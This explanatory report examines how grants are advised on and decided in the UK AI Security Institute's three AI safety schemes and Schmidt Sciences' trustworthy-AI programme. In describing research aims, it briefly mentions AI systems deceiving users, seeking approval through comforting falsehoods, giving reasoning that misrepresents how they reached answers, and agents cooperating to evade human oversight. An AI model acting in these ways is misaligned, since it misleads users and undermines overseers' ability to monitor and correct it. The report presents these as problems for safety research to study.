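# Who advises and who decides on AI safety grants at the UK AI Security Institute and Schmidt Sciences

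## The roles in a grant decision, shown in the Systemic Safety Grants

AI safety is the field of research and policy aimed at protecting people from harm caused by artificial intelligence. The UK government's *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024) defines it to include both present and future harms. Researchers may test whether an AI model will help a criminal break into a computer network, or study what happens to a hospital when its AI software fails. Alignment, one part of the field, is research on how to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, without harmful behaviour of their own.

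Four grant schemes pay for much of the AI safety research done outside AI companies. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs three of them: the Systemic Safety Grants, the Challenge Fund and the Alignment Project. The fourth belongs to Schmidt Sciences, an American philanthropy that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded with Wendy Schmidt.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the British government. It tests leading AI systems before companies release them, briefs policymakers on the risks and funds research elsewhere. Its *About* page in June 2026 listed a budget of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and over £15 million for grants. The institute grew out of a government taskforce in 2023 and was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025, so the early papers on its grants use the old name.

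AISI's leadership changed in the second half of 2026. Henry de Zoete became director in August, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026), and the interim director, Adam Beaumont, returned to the intelligence agency GCHQ. De Zoete had earlier advised the Prime Minister on AI and, according to the UK government's biography *Henry De Zoete*, led the strategy under which the institute was created. Nate Burnikell, previously deputy director of AISI's research unit, became chief strategy officer. AISI's web page for their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) calls de Zoete and Burnikell its "Directors". Jade Leung stepped down as chief technology officer at the end of September to become vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). In June, AISI's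 website also listed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair, Geoffrey Irving as chief scientist and Christopher Summerfield as research director.

AISI has also moved within government. It was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) when it set up its grant schemes, but the government broke DSIT up in July 2026. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* fact sheet assigned responsibility for AISI to the Cabinet Office. A companion announcement, *AI to power change at the heart of government*, placed it specifically in the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which also houses No. 10. At the end of November, the footer of AISI's website still listed the institute under DSIT.

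The AI Security Institute (AISI) caps awards from the Systemic Safety Grants and the Challenge Fund at £200,000 a project, according to its *Grants* page and the launch papers. The Alignment Project can pay up to £1 million, according to Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board* (2025), and has outside backers. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists the institute's Canadian counterpart, Amazon and the AI company Anthropic among AISI's partners in the project.

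| Scheme | Funder | Launch | Maximum grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic Safety Grants | AISI | 15 October 2024 | £200,000 |
| Challenge Fund | AISI | 5 March 2025 | £200,000 |
| Alignment Project | AISI and coalition funders | July 2025 | £1 million, with access to computing power on top |
| AI safety programme | Schmidt Sciences | By early 2025 | Differs from call to call |

### Advisers, reviewers, panels and decision makers

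The people involved in a grant decision have quite different powers. An *adviser* guides a scheme's direction, for instance by suggesting which problems it should address, and need not read any applications. An *external reviewer* is an outside expert who assesses individual proposals. An *assessment panel* compares the proposals that reviewers have assessed and recommends which to fund. The *decision maker* is the person or body whose approval commits the money.

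Advice to leave a topic out of a call for proposals can shut out everyone who works on it before anyone has applied. Reviewers can rule out an application but cannot award it a grant. The decision maker may approve a panel's recommended list unchanged or choose from it. Outsiders can tell which happened only if the funder publishes both the recommendations and the awards.

Public announcements tend to give most prominence to advisers. The UK government described the Alignment Project as guided by an advisory board that includes Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Bengio also sits on AISI's own advisory board, which is a separate body. A board can guide a project in this sense without voting on applications, so its fame is no evidence of who chose the grants. That requires an account of the selection itself, and AISI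 has published a fairly full one for the Systemic Safety Grants.

### What the Systemic Safety Grants were for

Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, announced £8.5 million for the scheme at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, as Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* reports. After a general election, the new Labour government opened applications on 15 October.

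Until then, AISI had concentrated on what AI models can do and how people might misuse them. The new scheme dealt with the institutions and infrastructure in which people use those models. AISI's *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* illustrates the difference with misinformation. A project to make a model's output more factual through further training was out of scope, while a project on how to build users' trust in legitimate digital content, even where AI output is often unreliable, was in scope.

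In the same guidance, AISI asked applicants to think two to five years ahead and said it was less interested in highly advanced capabilities that might take much longer to arrive. Its suggested questions included how insurers might price rare but enormous catastrophes, whether AI trading tools could collude without any human intending it, and what would make several transport systems fail at once. Other suggestions concerned courts, schools, farming and the emergency services. AISI described the list as starting points and invited applicants to propose their own problems.

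The AI Security Institute aimed to build a research field from the start. Its goals for the opening phase were to gain an initial understanding of the risks in key sectors, widen the community of researchers, and find promising remedies that later phases could promote. In its May 2024 notice, the government had described "exploratory or proof-of-concept grants", with larger bids to follow. A funder that wants a new field to reach many sectors has a reason to spread its awards when it makes the final choice, and ranking proposals by merit alone will not necessarily produce that spread.

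Applicants needed a UK host organisation that could receive the money, whether a university, business, civil society group or part of government. Foreign partners could join a team.

### From 300 applications to 20 grants

Summerfield and Shahar Avin led the programme within AISI. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge announced Avin's secondment to the institute for this role. For the assessment, AISI turned to the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which mostly funds university science, and Innovate UK, which supports innovation in business. Both are part of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public funder of research. The May 2024 notice had also named the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, as a partner, but AISI's later account of the selection mentions it only as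 the winner of one of the grants.

Applications closed on 26 November 2024. UKRI had used an open survey, its *Systemic AI Safety Grants Programme* reviewer request, to find experts willing to assess proposals between 28 November and 5 December. More than 150 reviewers assessed over 300 applications, an average of about two each if every proposal had one reader, or about six if every proposal had three. AISI does not state in its account how many reviewers read each proposal or what scoring rule turned their assessments into a shortlist.

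According to *Strengthening AI resilience*, by the AI Security Institute (AISI), the reviewers shortlisted 82 proposals. An expert panel chaired by Siân John then assessed those proposals for merit and potential impact. John is chief technology officer of the cybersecurity company NCC Group, and AISI also described her as a member of EPSRC, one of the two bodies that ran the assessment. AISI then made the final selection of 20.

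| Step | Who acted | Applications remaining | Share surviving the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submission | Applicants | Over 300 | |
| External review | More than 150 reviewers | 82 | At most 27% |
| Panel assessment | Panel under Siân John | Number recommended not given | Unknown |
| Final selection | AISI | 20 | 24% of the 82, over the last two steps together |

Fewer than one application in fifteen won a grant. The external reviewers, whom AISI did not name, turned away over 218 applications, so more than three quarters of the unsuccessful applicants never reached the panel or AISI's final choice. Only 62 more applications were rejected at the later steps, although the pass rates were similar, at 27% for external review and 24% afterwards.

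The gap in the third row of the table is the main obstacle to working out who chose the winners. If the panel recommended exactly 20 projects and AISI approved them all, the panel made the real choice and AISI's part was close to a formality. If the panel instead forwarded 40 unranked projects, AISI's staff chose which half to fund. The published account is consistent with either case. AISI says it "made the final selection", which suggests an active choice, though an institute might describe a routine approval in the same way.

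AISI made the decisions, but the individuals responsible are harder to identify. Its announcement thanked a "distinguished external panel" but named only the chair, and the other members' names do not appear to be public. AISI also did not say which of its officials made the selection, or whether anyone in DSIT had to approve the sums. Avin and Summerfield led the programme, so they are the obvious people to ask. But they may have left the choice to a committee or a more senior official, and CSER's announcement dates from before the first application came in. Hogarth, the chair of AISI, and Peter Kyle, the Secretary of State, both publicly supported the scheme at its launch, but this does not show that either helped choose the grants.

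The present directors' titles don't show who decided on these grants either. De Zoete took over after the awards. Burnikell has held several senior posts at AISI since 2023, but his official biography does not connect him with these grants.

### What AISI chose to fund

Most of the 20 awards follow the published priority closely. Carl Macrae of the University of Nottingham received a grant to develop ways to investigate and learn from AI safety incidents. The research centre of the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, is working with the firm Emlyn Square on AI in high-hazard environments. Alexander Babuta, Ardi Janjeva and Sam Stockwell of the Alan Turing Institute are studying how AI-enabled disinformation during a security incident could contribute to public disorder. All three projects focus on organisations or the public, with the AI model as part of the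 context.

A few awards were for work closer to the models themselves. Nick Hawes and the philosopher Ruth Chang, both at Oxford, won a grant for "AI and Hard Choices: The Parity Model". Parity is Chang's term for the relation between two options that can be compared although neither is better and they are not equal. AISI described this line of work as fundamental improvements to AI decision theory, meant to help AI systems make safer and more aligned choices. This is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of the scope rule, which excluded work on the models themselves. Either the assessors read the rule generously, or the application made a case about wider systems that is not evident from its title. The published scope is therefore a strong guide for applicants, but not a complete account of what the assessors would accept.

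Universities are the first-named organisation on 17 of the 20 projects, and Oxford leads three of these. The Alan Turing Institute, the Health and Safety Executive's centre and Newton's Tree lead the other three projects, with Newton's Tree working on the oversight of language models in clinical use. AISI had also invited businesses and civil society groups to apply, but it has not broken down the 300 applications by type of applicant, so it is impossible to tell whether universities did better in the assessment or applied in greater numbers.

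### The money and the missing second phase

Twenty grants of at most £200,000 each come to at most £4 million, which is the first-phase budget given in the government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*. The total may be lower, since AISI listed the winners without the size of each award. At least £4.5 million of the £8.5 million Donelan announced was left for later phases, which the government said it would launch "in due course".

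In May 2026, AISI's grants page showed no sign of a second phase. AISI described applications as closed and the 20 projects as still under way, and it called the scheme the first it had delivered. It did not explain there what happened to the other £4.5 million. It may have postponed the later phases, dropped them, or put the money into its newer schemes.

The break-up of DSIT has made this arrangement harder to repeat. According to City AM's *‘Phenomenal waste of time’*, UKRI is to move to the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. AISI is now the Cabinet Office's responsibility, so a second phase on the old model would require AISI to hand the assessment to bodies that answer to a different department.

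## The Challenge Fund and the Alignment Project

AISI opened its second grant scheme, the Challenge Fund, in March 2025 and its third, the Alignment Project, at the end of July. Applicants to either scheme begin with an expression of interest, a short form that AISI uses to choose who may submit a full proposal. Those it chooses develop the proposal with a Research Sponsor, one of AISI's experts. AISI's staff therefore work much more closely with applicants than they did in the Systemic Safety Grants, where outside reviewers drew up the shortlist.

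### What the Challenge Fund offered

The Challenge Fund had a £5 million budget, according to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*. Grants ran from £50,000 to £200,000, so the budget would cover 25 to 100 projects if AISI spent all of it on awards.

Business Wales' *Challenge Fund* lists the four priority areas as safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience. Safeguards protect against misuse, for example by stopping people from tricking a model into giving help it should refuse. Control research looks for ways humans can monitor an AI system and step in, even when the system acts on its own. Societal resilience covers many of the same problems as the Systemic Safety Grants, including failures in financial markets, healthcare and energy grids. At the launch, AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, named alignment and human oversight among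 the main open questions in technical AI safety. The Alignment Project took up both less than five months later.

On its grants page, the AI Security Institute also welcomed proposals outside the four areas. Researchers at universities and non-profit organisations anywhere in the world could apply, whereas the Systemic Safety Grants had required a UK host. Applicants had to propose work that would not happen without the grant.

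### Expressions of interest and Research Sponsors

AISI describes the procedure most fully in its papers for the Alignment Project. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allows applicants 500 words for the problem and their solution, 500 for the deliverables and timetable, and 200 for the budget. Applicants also list up to five relevant research outputs and choose the priority area that fits best, so whoever reads the form judges the idea on about 1,200 words and a publication record.

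AISI first checks that the applicant is eligible, that the organisation is legally registered and that its finances are sound. Research Sponsors then review the quality of the remaining applications, according to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). They apply five criteria:

- Relevance: the research fits the scheme's objectives, and the applicant understands the problem.
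- Feasibility: the team can carry out the plan with the time and money it requests.
- Innovation: the work goes beyond small improvements to existing research.
- Actionability: the project will produce concrete outputs, with a route by which others can use them.
- Capacity: the team has the expertise and track record to deliver, and its budget is reasonable.

An application must pass all five criteria to succeed. When applicants at a webinar on 11 August 2025 asked which criteria mattered most, AISI answered that it evaluates expressions of interest "holistically" and would shortlist them by their likelihood of winning funding. Reviewers therefore have more room to let a strong idea make up for a thin plan than they would if they judged each criterion separately.

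AISI then assigns each shortlisted applicant a Research Sponsor based on the proposal's subject. The two work together for three or four weeks in the Alignment Project, and typically for four to six in the Challenge Fund. The sponsor may comment on the scope, methods, risks and budget, and gives the application a final check before the applicant submits it.

Sponsors have no vote in the final assessment because AISI keeps them off the panel to avoid what it calls "advocacy bias". They are also not allowed to tell applicants the result. But sponsors help shape the proposals the panel reads, so a good sponsor may well improve a proposal's chances. If the project wins a grant, the sponsor usually holds monthly calls with the team.

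The Challenge Fund's first stage may have worked differently. AISI's grants page mentions sponsors only for full applications and does not identify who shortlisted the expressions of interest.

### The Challenge Fund's decisions

The government said at the launch that AISI would announce successful projects within 12 weeks. But AISI's own timetable allowed up to 30 weeks: up to 12 for shortlisting, four to six for work with a sponsor and up to 12 for the funding decision. Someone who applied on the closing date, 1 August 2025, might have waited until the end of February 2026.

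The Challenge Fund had received over a hundred applications after three months, according to the AI Security Institute's *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund*. Applicants had asked for a clearer and faster programme, so AISI published guidance on costs and revised its description of the priority areas to match its own research agenda. It also began paying grants monthly in arrears. Under the original terms, most teams would have had to finish the project before being paid, which is difficult for a small organisation.

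The Challenge Fund's final decision maker is harder to identify than that of the Systemic Safety Grants. UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches Challenge Fund* reports that the institute would make the decision, but AISI names no official, panel or board on its grants page, so there is no basis for assuming that the fund used the same final panel as the Alignment Project. The most likely place for a fuller answer is the application pack, where AISI put the detailed rules.

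AISI does not appear to have published a list of awards either. The government advertised the fund in March and again in July on Contracts Finder (2025), its website for public contracts and some grants. Both notices were last edited on 27 October 2025, almost three months after the deadline, and they list the opportunity as closed and show no winners. According to Contracts Finder (2025), a closed listing can mean that the department is still considering applicants or that it received no suitable offers. AISI could also have awarded grants without updating the notices.

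In the Alignment Project's clarification document, AISI encouraged unsuccessful Challenge Fund applicants to apply to the new scheme, so by August 2025 it had evidently rejected some applicants or expected to. It is unclear how many Challenge Fund projects, if any, AISI funded.

### The Alignment Project's aims and funders

The Alignment Project started on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million. AISI offered grants of £50,000 to £1 million and said that its partners might consider larger projects. Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, according to the UK government. Companies could also apply, but instead of a grant they might receive venture capital in exchange for a share of the business.

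The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* sets two broad research goals. The first, which corresponds to control, is to prevent AI systems from taking actions that endanger collective security, even if they attempt to. The second, which corresponds to alignment in the narrower sense, is to design systems that do not attempt such actions. AISI accepted theoretical and experimental work, as well as policy research that fitted the priorities, and said it had no preference between immediate and long-term benefits.

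Nine organisations backed the project alongside AISI at its launch, and six more joined in February 2026.

| Joined | Coalition funders |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | Canadian AI Safety Institute, Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), Schmidt Sciences, AWS, Anthropic, Halcyon Futures, Safe AI Fund, UKRI, Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) |
| February 2026 | OpenAI, Microsoft, the AI Safety Institute in Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures, Renaissance Philanthropy |

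AISI's application guidance allows each of these organisations to review and score applications by its own criteria. The clarification document says only that "certain funders" may add their own scoring. AISI does not say which of them did so in the first round, or how much their scores counted. The six newer members joined publicly on the day AISI announced the grants, so any part they played in choosing the grants would have come before their membership was public.

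### The seven advisers

The project's website says its expert advisers "will guide the direction and research focus", and gives a statement of support from each. Three of the seven work mainly in computer science theory or machine learning at American universities, and two study the human mind. ResearchConnect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme to Tackle Risks* names cryptography, computational complexity, cognitive science and benchmark design among the fields the project wanted to support. The AI Security Institute (AISI) also mentions learning theory, the mathematical study of how machines learn from data. AISI does not assign advisers to particular fields, so the last column of the table matches them to fields by expertise.

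| Adviser | Post and field | Stated reason for support | Closest part of the agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Professor at Université de Montréal; machine learning | Society has a responsibility to keep powerful systems controllable and aligned with human values | Both research goals |
| Zico Kolter | Head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University | The goals are simple to state, but making them concrete and meeting them as AI improves will take much more research | Learning theory and benchmarks |
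| Shafi Goldwasser | Professor at UC Berkeley and a research director at the Simons Institute; cryptography and complexity | AI is an attractive target for attackers, so provable guarantees are fundamental | Cryptography and computational complexity |
| Andrea Lincoln | Assistant professor at Boston University; theoretical computer science | Provable guarantees suit problems whose solutions must withstand optimisation pressure | Computational complexity |
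| Buck Shlegeris | Chief executive of Redwood Research; AI control | Technical research can show how severe the risks are and reduce them | Control |
| Sydney Levine | Research scientist at Google DeepMind; cognitive science of moral judgement | Alignment research may also help humans understand themselves | Cognitive science |
| Marcelo Mattar | Assistant professor at New York University; psychology and neural science | Cognitive science can guide the design of aligned AI and help anticipate its effects on thought and society | Cognitive science |

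In Lincoln's statement, "optimisation pressure" means a capable system's tendency to find any weakness in a rule while pursuing its goal. A mathematical proof could rule out whole classes of these weaknesses, while a test would cover only the cases someone thought to try. Goldwasser makes a similar argument about human attackers, but the two statements share several nearly identical phrases, so they may have come from a common draft.

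The website has "TBC" (presumably "to be confirmed") beside Levine's name, but the government listed Levine as a board member in July 2025 and again in February 2026.

The board's expertise roughly reflects the agenda, but AISI has also funded work outside that expertise. None of the seven members is an economist, yet one of the first grants went to a team including the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who are studying how rules and incentives could help govern AI systems. Another went to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, who want to make the results of AI training more predictable.

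### Who chose the Alignment Project's grants

In its clarification document of August 2025, the AI Security Institute divided the selection process among three groups. Research Sponsors review the expressions of interest. A formal assessment panel, independent of the sponsors, reviews the full applications and makes recommendations. A "Selection Board Panel" then decides which projects to fund. The seven advisers have no formal part in the process the document describes.

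AISI used different terms after the awards. Its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* says that "expert reviewers and a moderation board" assessed the full proposals. Research funders often use moderation to mean comparing reviewers' scores and correcting for harsh or generous markers. If AISI meant that, the moderation board was probably the assessment panel, and the announcement left out the Selection Board's later decision. AISI may instead have renamed the Selection Board or merged the two bodies. The webinar answers use a fourth name, "review committee", for the body that makes the final decision.

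Neither the clarification document nor the announcement names these bodies' members or shows whether they came from AISI, the coalition funders or elsewhere. AISI said it would consider conflicts of interest from the first stage onwards, but did not explain in the clarification document what would require someone to withdraw.

The board may not have made the final decision on every grant. AISI distinguishes projects that it funds directly from those in the wider Alignment Project, and says that the funding agreement is between "the funder(s)" and the host organisation. A company or philanthropy that pays for a project itself would normally have to approve the spending, even after the board had decided that the project deserved support.

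The government's descriptions of the advisers are less precise. At the launch, it said that AISI led the project and the advisory board guided it. In February 2026, the UK government's press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* said the project was "led by" the board. The release also credits AISI with spearheading the initiative and does not describe any decision the advisers made, so AISI's account of the selection process is better evidence. An adviser could still have served as an expert reviewer, but AISI does not say that any did.

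### Most applicants lost at the first stage

AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, in 8 countries.

| Step | Who acted, by the August 2025 plan | Applications remaining | Share surviving the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expression of interest | Applicants | Over 800 | |
| Eligibility checks and quality review | Project team and Research Sponsors | 101 | At most 13% |
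| Assessment of full proposals | Panel independent of the sponsors | Number recommended not given | Unknown |
| Funding decision | Selection Board Panel | 60 | 59% of the 101, over the last two steps together |

At least 699 applicants dropped out at the first stage and 41 at the second, so about 94% of those who left without a grant did so at the first stage. Some of the 699 may have failed the eligibility or financial checks, and some of the 41 may have withdrawn. Even if many did, the first stage would still be the main obstacle. More than half of the applicants who passed it received a grant.

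If AISI followed its published procedure, its own experts had more influence over who missed out than the panel and the board combined. The panel and board could choose only from the 101 proposals that the sponsors had let through. In the Systemic Safety Grants, external reviewers had this power.

The first review was also due to be quick. Applications closed on 10 September 2025, and AISI planned to announce the shortlist a week later. Sponsors could have started reading early applications in August, but they would have had only a few days for any that arrived near the deadline. AISI has not said how many sponsors took part or how many read each application. Unsuccessful applicants received no individual feedback, so they could not easily tell whether a reviewer had found the idea weak, doubted the team or considered the topic out of scope.

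AISI had planned to notify applicants of its final decisions between 5 and 19 November, but the government didn't announce the awards until 20 February 2026. The winners may have heard privately much earlier.

### The second round

AISI and the government said in February 2026 that a second round would open that summer. AISI's research priorities page still carried that forecast in March. By August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* had replaced the forecast with a notice that applications were closed and that AISI was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". AISI said it expected to run other academic grant programmes and directed researchers to its grants page for news.

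AISI gave no reason for the change, but its description of the money had also changed. In February it said new contributions had raised the total available for alignment research to £27 million. By August it said the first round had awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects. If the later statement is accurate, the first round used all of the announced fund, at an average of up to £450,000 a project, and a second round would have needed new money. The February figure may have included computing credits, so the average cash grant could be lower.

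The government reorganisation may have contributed. It broke up DSIT, whose funding portal applicants had used, after AISI forecast a summer round and before AISI said one was unlikely. AISI has not connected the two events. Researchers who missed out in 2025 can submit revised proposals to any future round of the Alignment Project, though AISI says it will reject exact copies.

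## Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme

Schmidt Sciences, one of the Alignment Project's backers, also runs its own AI safety programme. It launched the programme in February 2025 as AI Safety Science and now calls it the Science of Trustworthy AI. Its staff and external reviewers assess proposals. Schmidt Sciences does not appear to have published the reviewers' names or said who gives final approval.

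### Who runs the programme

Eric and Wendy Schmidt founded Schmidt Sciences in 2024, according to the organisation's *Eric and Wendy Schmidt*. Eric Schmidt publicly supported the safety programme at its launch, but neither founder has a role in the published selection procedure.

Mark Greaves is executive director of AI and Advanced Computing, the division that contains the programme. According to his Schmidt Sciences staff biography, which was still online in June 2026, he previously managed AI research programmes at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and at a US national laboratory.

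Michael Belinsky, a director in the division's AI institute, led the programme at its launch, according to Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025). His job now seems broader. His Schmidt Sciences biography, *Mike Belinsky*, mentions the institute's strategy and management and the design of its programmes, but not leadership of this one. *Michael Belinsky*, his entry in the online staff directory The Org, gives his title as "Director & Institute Lead".

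The programme's current lead appears to be James Fox, a senior science associate. His Schmidt Sciences biography, *James Fox*, lists him as its lead but uses the programme's old name, so the biography may be out of date. Fox did a doctorate on technical AI safety at Oxford and then directed research at the London Initiative for Safe AI, which houses researchers from several organisations.

At least two other staff members work on the programme. Peter Hase, a former researcher at Anthropic, Google and Meta, works on both this programme and one on interpretability (the study of how AI models work internally), according to Schmidt Sciences' *Peter Hase*. Ryan Gajarawala supports the programme and runs AI2050, a separate fellowship scheme. Schmidt Sciences' *Ryan Gajarawala* lists selection among Gajarawala's duties for AI2050. The biographies of Fox and Hase do not mention selection.

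Schmidt Sciences lists no advisory board on the programme's page, *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*, and does not seem to have named one elsewhere. Eric Schmidt and James Manyika co-chair its AI2050 fellowship, according to FAR.AI's *Adam Gleave Named Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Early Career Fellow* (2025). But a Schmidt Sciences job advertisement, *Senior Program Scientist, AI and Advanced Computing Institute*, lists AI2050 and the Science of Trustworthy AI as separate programmes, so their role in the fellowship is not evidence that they advise on the safety grants.

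### From AI Safety Science to the Science of Trustworthy AI

The first cohort had 27 projects with a combined budget of $10 million, an average of about $370,000 each. Their purpose was to find better ways to test large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, so that the models would cause less harm and make fewer mistakes. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, provided computing power, and OpenAI gave the researchers access to its models.

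The grantees included Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, a well-known critic of exaggerated claims about AI, and Bengio and Kolter, who later became advisers to the Alignment Project. One project, "Five Nines of Reliability for AI Agents", is named after the engineering standard of working 99.999% of the time. An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks, such as booking travel or writing software, with little supervision. Five of the 27 titles mention multi-agent systems, in which several agents interact, so Schmidt Sciences was funding such work more than a year before it joined other funders in a call on the subject.

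Schmidt Sciences opened its next call, *Safety in the Inference-Time Compute Paradigm*, on 8 April 2025. Inference-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering a question, rather than during training. Models that use more of it often write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. People can read that reasoning for signs of trouble, but it may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Applicants had until 30 April to submit a 500-word description of their idea. They could request up to $500,000 and had to deliver significant results within 12 to 18 months.

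The programme's page lists 20 projects on this theme. One examines whether monitoring a model's written reasoning will significantly improve safety. Another appears to be Aylin Caliskan's study of motivated reasoning, in which a model argues towards a conclusion it already favours. Caliskan, of the University of Washington, received $300,000 for this work, according to Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026).

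Caliskan's lab called the grant a "2025 Science of Trustworthy AI award", so Schmidt Sciences seems to have renamed the programme between the April 2025 call and the grant's announcement a year later. Schmidt Sciences' *News and Updates* contains no item about the change. The programme began with methods for testing and improving language models, and by 2026 it also covered predicting failures and supervising AI systems more capable than their human overseers.

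| Call | Timing | Largest grant on offer | Projects known by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Science, first cohort | Awards announced February 2025 | Not given in the announcement | 27 |
| Inference-time compute | Opened April 2025 | $500,000 | 20 |
| Science of Trustworthy AI | Closed 17 May 2026 | Over $5 million | None published |
| Joint call on multi-agent safety | Closed 8 August 2026 | $1 million | None published |

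Schmidt Sciences also runs two smaller exploratory programmes in related areas. The interpretability programme looks for ways to detect and correct deception by AI models. The other studies how groups of AI agents develop their own ways of communicating. *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (Stengel-Eskin, Kirby and Sirin, 2026) introduced a platform for experiments on this. Elias Stengel-Eskin and Simon Kirby, who lead the project, are university researchers, while their co-author Hale Sirin works for Schmidt Sciences, the funder.

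### The three research aims

Schmidt Sciences published a detailed agenda with the 2026 call. *Schmidt Sciences' request for proposals on the Science of Trustworthy AI* argues that the development of leading AI models "resembles alchemy more than a mature science". Developers add data and computing power and hope that good behaviour follows, but have little ability to predict what a model will do in new conditions.

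The first aim is to explain and forecast misalignment. One example in the agenda is a model that learns to seek users' approval when its developers wanted it to be helpful. Approval and helpfulness usually go together during training, so the model's scores may look fine. The problem appears when a user would be happier with a comforting falsehood. Researchers might look for signs inside the model that it has learned the wrong goal, or for early signals that predict which models will fail after release.

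The second aim covers measurement and correction. A lie detector for AI models might work well in the laboratory, but before a company relies on it, someone has to establish that it detects lying and not merely some feature of the test questions (construct validity). Its results should also predict how models behave in real use (predictive validity), and it has to keep working after developers start training models against it. For correction, Schmidt Sciences wants methods that change what a model has learned, since training can make a model give acceptable answers without removing the tendency that produced the bad ones.

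The third aim concerns how humans can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot check themselves. One proposed solution is debate, in which two models argue for different answers in front of a less capable judge, who may then recognise a flaw they would not have found alone. Most research on such methods has been theoretical, and Schmidt Sciences wants experiments that show when these methods fail. The third aim also includes risks from groups of agents, such as agents cooperating to avoid human oversight.

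Applicants did not have to address the agenda's questions exactly as worded, but they had to advance its scientific objectives. Whoever wrote the agenda therefore had considerable influence over the grants before any proposals arrived. Schmidt Sciences presents the agenda as its own and does not credit individual staff or outside advisers.

### How the 2026 call worked

Researchers at universities, national laboratories and non-profits anywhere in the world could apply. Schmidt Sciences' *Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions* states that the organisation receiving the money needed American charitable status or an equivalent by the final stage of selection. Companies could join a project but not lead it. Research intended to advocate particular laws or policies was out of scope.

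Applicants could enter either or both of two tiers and submit several proposals to each. Tier 1 offered up to $1 million and Tier 2 offered $1 million to $5 million or more, both for one to three years. A Tier 2 grant could therefore be ten or more times the 2025 maximum. Schmidt Sciences said it was most interested in ambitious Tier 2 projects that could change "what the field believes is possible". Applicants could also ask for computing time, help from professional software engineers and credits for commercial AI models.

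Staff and external reviewers then assessed the proposals against six criteria.

| Criterion | What the assessors looked for |
|---|---|
| Research agenda fit | Engagement with the purpose behind the agenda's questions |
| Scientific quality and rigour | Sound methods and findings that apply beyond the case studied |
| Potential impact | A real advance in the field and a plausible way for it to reduce risks from leading AI systems |
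| Feasibility and scope | A project of the right size for its budget and duration |
| Team expertise | The necessary skills, and enough of the team's time |
| Cost effectiveness | A reasonable budget that matches the planned work |

Schmidt Sciences applied these criteria to both tiers, with a higher bar for Tier 2. In that tier, it gave priority to projects that were a main focus for the lead researcher. In the call, it said it would prefer proposals from several researchers and laboratories working together, but in its answers to applicants it said collaboration between institutions was welcome, not required. A single laboratory could apply, but probably with a weaker chance.

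Schmidt Sciences also listed four common reasons why proposals fail. Some have no central focus. Some are vague about methods, promising to "explore" a subject without describing the experiments or what the results will be compared with. Some don't explain what would follow if the project succeeded, or what researchers would learn if it didn't.

The remaining reason concerns new tools, benchmarks and evaluations. Applicants need a convincing argument that the proposed test measures the right thing, predicts behaviour and stays useful once developers try to make their models pass it. Several projects in the first cohort involved benchmarks, but a similar proposal would not necessarily succeed in 2026.

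Indirect costs, such as buildings and administration, could make up no more than 10% of the project, or $100,000 of a $1 million award. A university that normally charges more would have to accept the lower rate or find the difference elsewhere.

When a large project wins the competition, Schmidt Sciences usually pays for it through a series of one-year gifts or grants, and each renewal depends on the team's progress. In most three-year projects, someone there therefore has to decide at least twice whether to continue the funding. Schmidt Sciences may pay several years in advance where the law requires a university to have the money before hiring a researcher.

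Schmidt Sciences has not explained how it uses the assessments to reach a decision. The external reviewers might score every proposal or only those shortlisted by staff, and staff might be free to overrule the reviewers. No published document shows whether Fox, Greaves or someone more senior approves the awards, or whether a $5 million grant needs higher approval than a $500,000 one.

### No published awards from the 2026 call

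Schmidt Sciences promised decisions by summer 2026. In September, the programme's page still listed only the two earlier cohorts. On 23 November, its home page included October announcements of 28 new AI2050 fellows and a $10 million award for AI in the humanities, but nothing about the Science of Trustworthy AI.

This is weak evidence that it has made no awards. Schmidt Sciences' news list doesn't announce the inference-time compute grants either, though those projects clearly exist. Applicants may already have heard privately. Universities may be the first to reveal the winners, as Caliskan's lab did in April 2026, a year after the call for that cohort. Schmidt Sciences' *Awardees* directory is another place to check. It labels people by programme, and lists Maksym Andriushchenko, for instance, under the Science of Trustworthy AI.

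### The joint call on multi-agent safety

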